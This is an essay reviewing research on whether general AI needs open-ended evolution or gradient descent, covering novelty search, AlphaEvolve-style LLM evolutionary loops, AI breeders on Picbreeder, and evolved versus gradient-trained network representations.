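AXIOM, an agent from the AI company Verses, uses active inference without neural networks or backpropagation (*AXIOM*, 2025). It groups the pixels of a video game into objects and sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. It describes their movement with a growing collection of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing, and learns which pattern and reward follow from each situation. When no existing component of its model explains an observation well enough, it adds a new one. Every 500 frames, it looks for components it can merge without making its predictions worse. To choose an action, it simulates up to 512 plans and favours those with the best combination of expected reward and expected information.

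Verses compared it with two deep-learning agents known for learning from little data, BBF and DreamerV3. Each agent played ten simple games for 10,000 steps, and the table shows the total reward averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
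| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM came first in six games, tied for first in Aviate and Jump, and came last in Cross and Drive, although its developers describe it as at least on par in every game. Its lead over DreamerV3 in Impact is smaller than the variation between runs. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It took about as long to train as BBF, roughly half an hour per game, because the time it spent planning offset its faster learning.

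Much of AXIOM's advantage probably comes from knowledge that its developers built in. It assumes that scenes consist of objects, that objects move in simple ways, and that they mostly affect their nearest neighbours. The games, with their plain single-coloured shapes, fit these assumptions well. The developers call the hand-built assumptions a limitation and want future versions to learn them from data.

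The reward for information, which is typical of active inference, contributed little. When Verses removed it, the average score rose in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. Merging components mattered more. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

Verses calls the method gradient-free, but the paper's appendix describes its parameter updates as natural-gradient steps. Most of them have the form

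new value = (1 − ρ) × old value + ρ × target value

where ρ is a step size, and the target value comes from counts and averages of what the agent has seen. The parameter moves part of the way to the target, which amounts to a step downhill on the variational free energy. AXIOM can work out these steps directly because it consists of simple probability distributions, whereas a deep network needs backpropagation. It also ran on an ordinary GPU and played for a score that people had defined, so by Jaeger's standards it is no more of an agent than the networks it beat.

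## Whether general intelligence needs open-ended evolution

The case for open-ended evolution rests on the fact that Darwinian evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence from scratch, and it had no fixed goal. Organisms survived and reproduced in whatever ways worked, and one lineage among millions became able to do physics. Gradient descent, by contrast, lowers a loss that someone chose in advance.

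The fact that evolution produced general intelligence is weak evidence that evolution is necessary for it, since engineers often achieve by other means what nature achieved by evolution. Defenders of open-ended evolution therefore also argue that when a goal is ambitious enough, rewarding progress towards it misdirects the search. If general intelligence is such a goal, a method that optimizes for it directly will get stuck.

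### Deception in a maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the term "deception" for cases where a score penalizes steps needed to reach the goal. One of their examples is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, so a person has to push them together first to get free. Any score that rewarded moving the fingers apart would penalize that first step.

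Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using six distance sensors and four sensors that gave the rough direction of the goal. They evolved the networks with NEAT, which evolves a network's wiring along with its weights. They kept NEAT's settings the same and changed only the rule for choosing which robots reproduced. One rule favoured robots that finished close to the goal, and another picked robots at random. The third, novelty search, favoured robots that finished somewhere new, regardless of where the goal was.

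Novelty search measures newness as the average distance to the k most similar earlier behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's behaviour, measured as its final position, and the μᵢ are its k nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of past novel behaviours. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2, while one that stops 20, 25 and 30 units away scores 25. The maze experiments used squared distances instead. Once many robots have ended in the same dead end, another robot that finishes there scores close to zero.

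| Runs that solved the maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, dead ends lead close to the goal, and a robot has to pass through areas with much worse scores to succeed. Rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better there than choosing them at random. Even in the medium maze, rewarding closeness took about three times as many trials as novelty search.

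The last row shows a weakness of novelty search. With the walls gone, robots could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside without learning anything about mazes. The method also depends on a human to decide which differences in behaviour matter. When Lehman and Stanley described each behaviour by its distance from the goal instead of its position, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

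All three versions used evolution, so the experiment compares rewards and doesn't test evolution against gradient descent. A gradient method that rewarded closeness could run into the same dead ends, and one that rewarded novelty could avoid them. Reinforcement learning already has curiosity rewards of this kind.

Gradient descent can easily reach some targets that goal-directed evolution can't. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, let visitors breed pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Its users discovered recognisable images, such as a car, that nobody had set out to make. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that when researchers set one of these images as a target, evolution fails to reproduce it, but gradient descent works well on a network whose wiring they fix beforehand. This weakens the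 claim that aiming directly for an ambitious goal leads every kind of search astray. The problem remains, though, because the researchers already had the picture, whereas an inventor doesn't know in advance what the invention looks like.

### Clune's three pillars

Jeff Clune applies the argument to AI as a whole. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two ways of reaching general AI. In the manual approach, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would instead learn as much of the design as possible, starting from something simple. It rests on three pillars:

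- searching automatically for network architectures
- learning the learning algorithm itself, so that a system gets better at learning new tasks
- generating the environments and training data that a learner needs, in a useful order

Clune considers the third the hardest and least understood. A program that plays against itself gets ever stronger opponents, but no amount of practice at Go will teach it to write poetry or drive a car. POET, which Clune helped develop, was an early attempt to change the environment too. It evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that cross them, and sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another. Its agents eventually crossed terrains that agents trained directly on those terrains could not.

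Clune argues that researchers shouldn't simply reward intelligence, using Stanley and Lehman's example of breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so selection would have no differences to act on. Even if scores did vary, selecting for higher ones might favor steps that don't lead to intelligence.

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, avoids the first of these problems. The loss falls as soon as the network learns that some words are more common than others, and it can keep falling as the network learns grammar, facts and some reasoning. Developers got broad abilities by optimizing something other than intelligence, which fits the argument from deception. But they used a single fixed objective, which should fail if the argument is right.

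Clune also doesn't claim that general intelligence needs open-ended evolution. Clune calls the AI-generating approach "the only approach that we are certain can work", because it worked on Earth, and expects it to reach general intelligence first, though with high uncertainty. For the outer loop, which improves the learning algorithm, Clune writes that "evolution is not required" and gives policy gradients, a form of reinforcement learning, as an alternative. Clune wants algorithms to do more of the designing, and gradient descent could be one of them.

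### A definition by novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as organisms, theorems or ways of playing a game. An observer who has studied the first t artifacts tries to predict a later one, number T, with an expected error of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

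- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose an observer studies the first 10 versions of a Go program, then predicts how later versions will play, with an error of 2 for version 20 and 3 for version 30. This rise in error counts as novelty if even less predictable versions always follow. If studying five more versions cuts the error on version 20 to 1.5, the system is also learnable at version 20.

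Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because its play was both novel and learnable. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, and the experts could improve by studying them. A television showing random static isn't novel in this sense, because an observer soon learns the statistics of the static, and what follows never becomes less predictable. If someone keeps switching the static to arbitrary new patterns, the output is novel but not learnable, since seeing earlier patterns doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

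Like plain static, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer able to model the whole dataset would eventually stop being surprised. A human might never reach that point, so whether the model counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues also accept that such a model could become open-ended if it were retrained on new data, or if it combined ideas within a prompt and checked them against something external.

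"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended because it has to do many things better than any human, and open-ended invention is how people and societies gain new knowledge. This argument is about superhuman intelligence, so a system that could do what an ordinary person can do might still count as generally intelligent without making new discoveries indefinitely.

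The argument also doesn't require evolution. By this definition, a system can be open-ended with a fixed objective and no evolving population. AlphaGo, for example, learned by gradient descent, partly from games against itself, and its goal of winning never changed. Evolutionary algorithms are only one of four routes Hughes and colleagues suggest, alongside reinforcement learning, self-improvement and automatic task generation.

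They do rule out relying on passive data. In 2024 they predicted that scaling alone would soon plateau for models trained on such data. Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Progress since 2024 doesn't test the prediction cleanly, because training has moved in the direction they recommended.

### Does training already do evolution's work?

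Evolution's success shows that it was sufficient for general intelligence, given a planet and a few billion years, but not that it is necessary. A stronger reply is that AI training already includes a counterpart of evolution.

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares pretraining to evolution rather than to a person's education. Training uses far more text than anyone could read, needs many examples to add a skill, and can erase an old skill when adding a new one. These differences from human learning look like defects in an education, but they would be expected if pretraining corresponds to evolution, which was also slow and compressed an enormous amount of ancestral experience into DNA. Under this comparison, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from the instructions and examples in its prompt.

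On this view, the developers of language models have already provided an equivalent of the evolutionary stage, using a faster method. Buckman admits the analogy is imperfect. Large models have more parameters than human DNA could store, and a model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a newborn baby.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compares training to the learning a person does in a lifetime, and the genome to the code that engineers write. Nothing inside the system corresponds to evolution, because engineers design the learning algorithm. Byrnes expects them to keep doing so, because automated search suits programs that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms rest on a few general principles, and each trial can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

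In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects to drawing lessons from evolution at all. Pope was responding to the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did. Pope attributes the human leap to an unusual inefficiency in evolution. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, but death erases nearly all of them and the genome changes only slightly. Once culture could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge grew roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution could have built it up.

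AI developers have no reason to copy this waste. Pope argues that the best known way to get capability from a given amount of computing power is to train one large model, and that splitting the computing power among millions of tiny models would do much worse. If Pope is right, evolving a large population of models, each trained from scratch, would take more computing power to reach general intelligence than training one large model, which counts directly against the claim that evolution is needed in practice.

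In a later reply, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes says that Pope explains only part of human progress. Evolution and science both generate variations, select the ones that work, and build new variations on those. Pope's account of culture explains how people pass ideas on, but hardly covers selection or open-ended accumulation. When Byrnes wrote, publicly available language models could evaluate whether an idea made sense, but those evaluations didn't permanently change the model's stored knowledge.

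Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics. AI systems can improve in a similar way if a proof checker tells them which of their attempts are correct. Law, business and philosophy have no such checker, and people in those fields rely on their own judgment of what makes sense. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes doubts that a model could make up for the missing checker by training on its own conclusions, because it would lock in its mistakes and build on them.

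Since Byrnes wrote the reply, AI systems have proved long-standing conjectures on their own. Those proofs show that AI can go beyond the knowledge it started with, but mathematics is the field where an outside judge is easiest to supply. The missing ingredient Byrnes describes is lasting improvement without such a judge. A population of competing models wouldn't provide it, since something would still have to decide which was right.

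Evolution may still have one advantage over gradient descent. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gradient descent can learn far more patterns because it adjusts billions of parameters directly, while natural selection must pass everything through a genome of about 750 megabytes. But selection can change how the whole organism develops, whereas gradient descent only adjusts parameters within a fixed architecture, so the supplement suggests that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks. Engineers can, however, change the architecture between training runs. The supplement also offers a "wild guess" that the language models of 2024 seemed shallow because they relied on a vast number of memorized patterns and could take only a limited number of sequential steps to produce each piece of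 text. It adds that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow.

### An inheritance with two readings

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with much of what evolution and culture produced. People who think general intelligence requires evolution can therefore argue that gradient descent has only copied the results of evolution, which remains the only process known to have created intelligence from nothing.

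Pope draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that humans became so versatile because culture kept improving and widening what each generation could learn from, and that no small change to the brain could have done the same. A model trained on that culture benefits from it directly, so AI developers don't have to repeat evolution starting from bacteria.

Both readings can be right because they address different questions. The first is whether gradient descent could have produced intelligence in a world that had none, which we can't determine from current language models. The second is what developers need to add now, and they can treat the inheritance as a resource like any other.

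What language models inherit from human text may also help open-ended search. Earlier systems could produce endless new things but couldn't tell which of them mattered to people. Hughes and colleagues expect language models to be able to judge this, because human text contains so much evidence of what people find interesting. A model could then both propose variations and judge them.

### Language models inside an evolutionary loop

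Several systems already use a gradient-trained model to propose changes and selection to decide which ones survive. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, did this for short mathematical programs. Its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) works on larger ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the loop, which one can follow on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible:

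1. A person writes instructions, a simple starting program that places the circles, and an evaluator. The evaluator rejects any packing with overlaps and otherwise returns the sum of the radii.
2. The system takes a program from its database, say one that scores 2.50, and puts it in a prompt.
3. A language model rewrites part of the program. It might replace a regular grid with smaller circles at the edges.
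4. The evaluator runs the new program. If the circles overlap, the program is out. Suppose they don't, and the sum is 2.58.
5. The new program ranks well enough to join the database, where it can become a parent in a later round.

If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill with near copies. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows two techniques from evolutionary computing. It can keep several separate populations, called islands, or use MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind.

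The language model has read a great deal of code and makes changes that a programmer might try, so the variation here is far from random, and most of the knowledge in the loop came from gradient descent. The goal is also fixed, because the evaluator never changes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that themselves search for a solution, so that one compute-heavy call to the language model could lead to many lightweight computations. People still chose each problem and how to score its solutions.

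The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and others introduced in 2025, applies the loop to the system's own code. It keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, and has it rewrite its own code, while the underlying language model stays the same. Its developers reported that the share of tasks it solved on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Versions that always built on the latest agent, without an archive, did worse. This supports keeping a range of earlier agents, although the search again followed a fixed test score.

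More recent work has added learning or planning to the loop. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged, with TTT-Discover (2026), which adapts them to the problem. TTT-Discover uses reinforcement learning during the search, so each gradient update makes proposals like the successful ones more likely, and it keeps good earlier solutions as starting points. It found a slightly better bound than AlphaEvolve on a problem about overlapping sets posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The two systems used different models and budgets, so we can't tell from this result how much the gradient updates contributed.

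The Zarankiewicz paper used an AlphaEvolve-style search for tables of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern, and found new bounds. *AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) uses persistent agents to propose programs, and these agents design and run their own experiments. As the proposer does more of the work, less of the success can be attributed to selection.

### What selection adds when the proposer stays the same

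*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods that don't use scores to guide the search. Random sampling generates many separate programs with a language model and keeps the best one at the end. Sequential sampling shows the model a random handful of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and prompts it for more. Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems.

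| Problem (higher is better) | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six, so selecting parents by score added little at this budget. AlphaEvolve led on the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Its lead suggests that a longer or better-informed search can still improve results. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

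The comparison didn't fully control for the proposer. The simpler methods used only Google's strongest Gemini 2.5 model, while ShinkaEvolve mixed it with two cheaper Gemini 2.5 models. ShinkaEvolve also had just one run per problem because of the cost.

Reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search method. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one of the problems, an uncertainty inequality, so that programs could search a wider class of functions. Every method's best result improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482, where lower is better. Human experts made that change. An open-ended process would have to find such reformulations itself, and the tested systems don't search for them.

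*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analyzed 121 runs of four such agents. Typically, about 30% of the lines of code that a run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The agents most often adjusted numerical settings, although structural changes to the algorithm were more likely to raise the score.

They then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numbers, using a standard optimizer with 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best one from the whole run. In one run, evolution had reached 0.521, and tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. Much of the later evolution was therefore an inefficient way of adjusting numbers. The early structural changes still mattered, because the optimizer needed a good program to start from.

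These results come from problems with clear scores and runs of about a hundred to several hundred rounds, which is very short by evolutionary standards. They show that today's hybrids get most of their strength from the model and the set-up. Selection might still matter more over a much longer search.

### AI agents as the breeders of Picbreeder

Picbreeder allows a test without a score. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the website and replaced its visitors with AI models that can read images. In each session, an agent starts afresh or picks a picture from a shared archive. It sees 15 variants at a time, chooses one or more as parents, and after 20 generations publishes a picture with a title. Nobody tells it what to make. Earle and colleagues ran each experiment for 2,000 sessions and repeated it six times.

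They measured how closely the archive's pictures matched a list of 1,824 everyday things, how varied the pictures looked, and how varied their descriptions were.

| Who chose | Match to everyday things | Visual variety | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| AI agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI agents, a quarter of choices within sessions random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
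| AI agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Chance alone | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The AI agents made recognisable pictures, but their archives were hardly more varied than those made by chance. They kept returning to the same few pictures and published dozens of near copies of a fox or a fishbone. People also made bigger jumps between subjects. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while an AI lineage reached its car through a car seat and a dashboard.

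Replacing a quarter of the agents' choices within sessions with random ones made the archive more varied, though the pictures were less sharp. This is fair evidence that random variation is useful when the selector's preferences are fixed. More memory did not prevent repetition, as agents that could see their last ten steps filled several archives with almost photographic pictures of soda cans.

Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities, each described briefly in the prompt, brought their scores close to the human scores, and slightly above them for variety of descriptions. The agents' scores are inflated, because 10 to 20% of their pictures were busy, meaningless patterns that the captioning model described in many different ways. Earle and colleagues still judged the human archive more evocative and diverse.

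Most of these experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model from the same family, did worse and focused more narrowly on perfecting particular images, though stronger models may still favor a wider range of images.

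## Whether gradient descent learns worse internal representations

Earle and colleagues compared the pictures that people and AI agents bred on Picbreeder. Another argument for open-ended search is based on the internal workings of the networks that drew the people's pictures. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can give the same outputs but compute them very differently, and that ordinary gradient training tends to produce worse internal representations. If they are right, a better test score doesn't show that a network has learned something it can build on.

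### Networks that draw one picture

Each Picbreeder picture has its own small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which runs once for every pixel to draw the picture. The network takes the pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, and outputs its hue, saturation and brightness.

Neurons in a CPPN use functions that include sines, which repeat, and bell curves, which are symmetric. A neuron that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 outputs 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If a later neuron makes a dark spot at a certain height wherever that output is 0.56, it draws two eyes. Changing the 0.56 to 0.20 moves both eyes outwards, to 0.71 and −0.71. A network could also draw the eyes with two unrelated neurons, one for each side, but then changing one neuron would make the face lopsided.

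NEAT, the algorithm that breeds these networks, starts with very small ones. A mutation can change a weight (the strength of a connection), add a connection, or insert a neuron into an existing connection. NEAT also numbers each new piece so it can match up the parts of two parents when it crosses them. Visitors to Picbreeder chose which networks to breed. Earle and colleagues used a record of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.

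### Two skulls

One of the published pictures looks like a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that produces it into regular layers without changing what it computes, because gradient descent had got stuck in all three attempts on the original wiring. They then gave a copy of the layered network random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, the two pictures looked the same. Kumar and colleagues call this training SGD, but each step used all 65,536 pixels, so it had none of the batch noise that distinguishes SGD from plain gradient descent.

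A CPPN's inputs are only pixel positions, so plotting a neuron's value at every pixel shows everything it computes as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are symmetric from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the gradient-trained copy, the neurons show a patchwork with fine ripples that look nothing like a skull, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

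Kumar and colleagues also swept the weights, changing one at a time through a range of values while the others stayed fixed. One weight in the evolved skull network changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. Changing a weight in the copy distorts the picture without any clear meaning. They found the same contrast between evolved networks and copies for images of a butterfly and an apple. A single weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around, while weights that change the size of the copy's apple also alter its stem.

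They call the structure of the copies a fractured entangled representation (FER). It is fractured because the information about one concept is split into separate, redundant pieces, such as the two sides of the skull. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other, such as the apple's size and its stem. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network computes each concept once, reuses it, and keeps independent features apart, much as a well-written program defines each function once instead of repeating copied code.

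The copy might be orderly in a way that single neurons don't reveal, because a layer can store a feature as a combination of several neurons. To check this, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the pictures for the combinations that varied most in each layer. These pictures were slightly tidier but still far less orderly than the evolved network's. They also swept the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the layer is divided up, and again only the evolved skull changed sensibly. The fault also appeared in networks that used only ReLU, a simple function common in deep learning.

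### Is gradient descent to blame?

Left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations of the skull image's ancestry, long before anything looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent instead optimized directly for the finished image. Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains much of the difference in internal representations.

They use "conventional SGD" to mean training a fixed architecture towards a single target. They expect evolutionary algorithms that pursue one fixed objective to have the same fault, so they don't blame gradient descent itself. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder pictures. These networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests fracture, although network size isn't a direct measure of it. Picbreeder's open-ended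 search may therefore have mattered more than its use of evolution.

The weight sweeps also favour the evolved network, because a sweep makes the same kind of change as a NEAT mutation. Visitors kept choosing among mutated pictures, so lineages in which random changes gave attractive results had an advantage. Gradient descent had no such pressure, since its loss depended only on the picture at the current weights. Kumar and colleagues can reply that this is their point, because learning also moves through nearby weights, and a network is hard to improve if most small changes to its weights break it. But gradient descent doesn't choose its steps at random, so a network that random changes ruin may still have good directions for learning. The sweeps don't test that.

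The skull was also never a target of the evolutionary search, which could end at any image its networks could produce. So the comparison doesn't show that open-ended search can find a tidy network for a task chosen in advance.

### Gradient training with different depths and wiring

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looks for conditions in which gradient descent finds tidier networks. The researchers first kept an evolved network's wiring, gave its adjustable weights new random values and trained them. Some neurons became symmetric, though this depended heavily on the settings.

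They then looked for good wiring without starting from an evolved network, using a method called similarity-based pruning. The method trains a dense network, removes one of any two neurons in the same layer whose pictures are too similar, then retrains the rest and repeats. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons had clearer, more symmetric patterns. Other pruning methods that kept a similar number of weights didn't have this effect, so the choice of connections mattered more than their number.

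To score a network, Do and colleagues change each nonzero weight in turn and have an AI model compare the new picture with the old one. The score is the share of weights that pass this comparison.

| Compositional score | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
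| Similarity-based pruning, Muon with more steps | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Evolved originals (probable) | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Adam and Muon are both forms of gradient descent. Muon makes the directions within each update more independent of one another, and the extra steps increase that independence. The last row probably shows the evolved networks' scores, because the three standard methods and three optimizer settings account for all the others. If so, the best gradient-trained networks scored 29% to 42% as high as the evolved ones.

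The scores are rough because Do and colleagues define a pass in two conflicting ways. In their main text, a weight passes if the picture still shows the same object. But they prompted the AI model to judge whether there is a meaningful change, such as a new part or a different shape. A network could do well by one definition and badly by the other.

Depth also mattered. For the skull, the tidy structure appeared with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13. Do and colleagues can estimate a suitable depth from how well the picture compresses, but only to within six layers either way, so finding the right depth still takes a search.

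Do and colleagues explain this narrow range by counting solutions. A wide network has many more ways to spread a computation over redundant neurons than to do each part once, so tidy solutions make up a smaller share as the network grows. This would count against scaling, at least when the task stays the same. In a toy task that combined three stripe patterns, gradient descent found tidy solutions most often at the smallest width the theory allows, six neurons per layer, and less often in wider networks. But the theory's figures conflict. For this task, they calculate that tidy solutions make up at most 0.26% of the total at the best width and depth, but elsewhere they say the share at the best width and depth approaches 100%.

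### A training objective that rewards regularity

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent but changed its objective. Two of them, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the original FER paper.

They add a second network, called a unified factored organizer (UFO), to the training. It is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input through a narrow bottleneck, in some cases just two numbers, and then tries to reconstruct it. Here the input is activity inside the main network, such as one neuron's value at every pixel. The autoencoder can reconstruct a regular pattern more easily than an irregular one, so the main network trains on

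total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much regularity counts. Sheppard and colleagues first rescale the activity to a standard mean and spread, so the main network can't reduce the error simply by making its activity weaker. The autoencoder also learns during training, but only from the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular patterns it is supposed to discourage.

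Successful runs on the butterfly produced neurons with clearer, more symmetric pictures than ordinary gradient descent did, although the butterfly's small body was slightly less accurate. The results varied with the random starting weights, and Sheppard and colleagues judged them by eye.

Sheppard and colleagues measured grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. The task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and recorded when it could solve at least 99% of the other half. With weight decay alone, a standard technique that keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, this took a median of 98,000 training steps over eight runs.

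| Activity the UFO compresses | Learns from the best-reconstructed activity | Learns from all activity | Random and never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention link, across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's attention links, on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| One neuron, across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's neurons, on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

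An attention link determines how much a transformer uses one symbol when it processes another. Regularizing each link separately cut the median number of steps to 8,000, about a twelfth of the baseline, and all eight runs succeeded. Without weight decay, the same regularization cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of the eight runs failed.

Some of the gain came from forcing activity through a bottleneck, since even an autoencoder with fixed random weights cut the median to 33,000 steps in one setting. The step counts exclude the compute used to train the second network. Sheppard and colleagues also chose a weight decay at which the baseline takes about 100,000 steps, so the advantage might be smaller against a baseline tuned for speed.

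Gradient descent with weight decay alone also solved the task in every run, and highly regular patterns gradually formed inside a network trained this way. Gradient descent can therefore find an orderly solution without a UFO, at least for a small task with a simple rule.

These results weaken the claim that good representations need open-ended search. Sheppard and colleagues trained their networks on a fixed objective, with no population, archive or human breeder, yet the networks became more regular and generalized sooner. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that gradient descent doesn't need to be replaced. Supporters of open-ended search can point out that evolved networks inspired the regularizer, and that evolved networks probably still lead by a wide margin on Do and colleagues' scores.

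### From pictures to language models

In Kumar and colleagues' analogy, each pixel stands for one possible input to a language model, and the whole picture for everything the model can do. But the skull network was trained on every pixel it was tested on, so its training did little to encourage reusing patterns. A language model is trained on only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and has to reuse what it has learned in order to do well on the rest.

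Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might treat the two sides of a skull as one pattern. Do and colleagues trained a single network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, and found no tidy structure in it. However, three pictures are far too few to settle the question.

Gradient descent may learn better representations from more varied data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that vision models learn to represent concepts as separate parts that add together when their training data covers many combinations of those concepts. More data without that variety isn't enough, and large pretrained vision models represent concepts this way only partly. Redhardt, Akram and Schug found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) that standard networks learn to handle new combinations when both the data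 and the model get larger.

However, the result in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* holds only if the training data covers enough of the range of tasks. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that fully systematic recombination will require fundamental changes to architectures or training. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), language models learned to combine programming steps in new ways from a few examples that offered no shortcut, but not from ten times as much data with shortcuts.

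These limits support Kumar and colleagues' main worry, that models with fractured representations will handle new material poorly at the frontier of knowledge, where data is scarce. AI's recent proofs in mathematics are evidence against a strong version of that prediction, though proof checkers can make up for some of the missing data.

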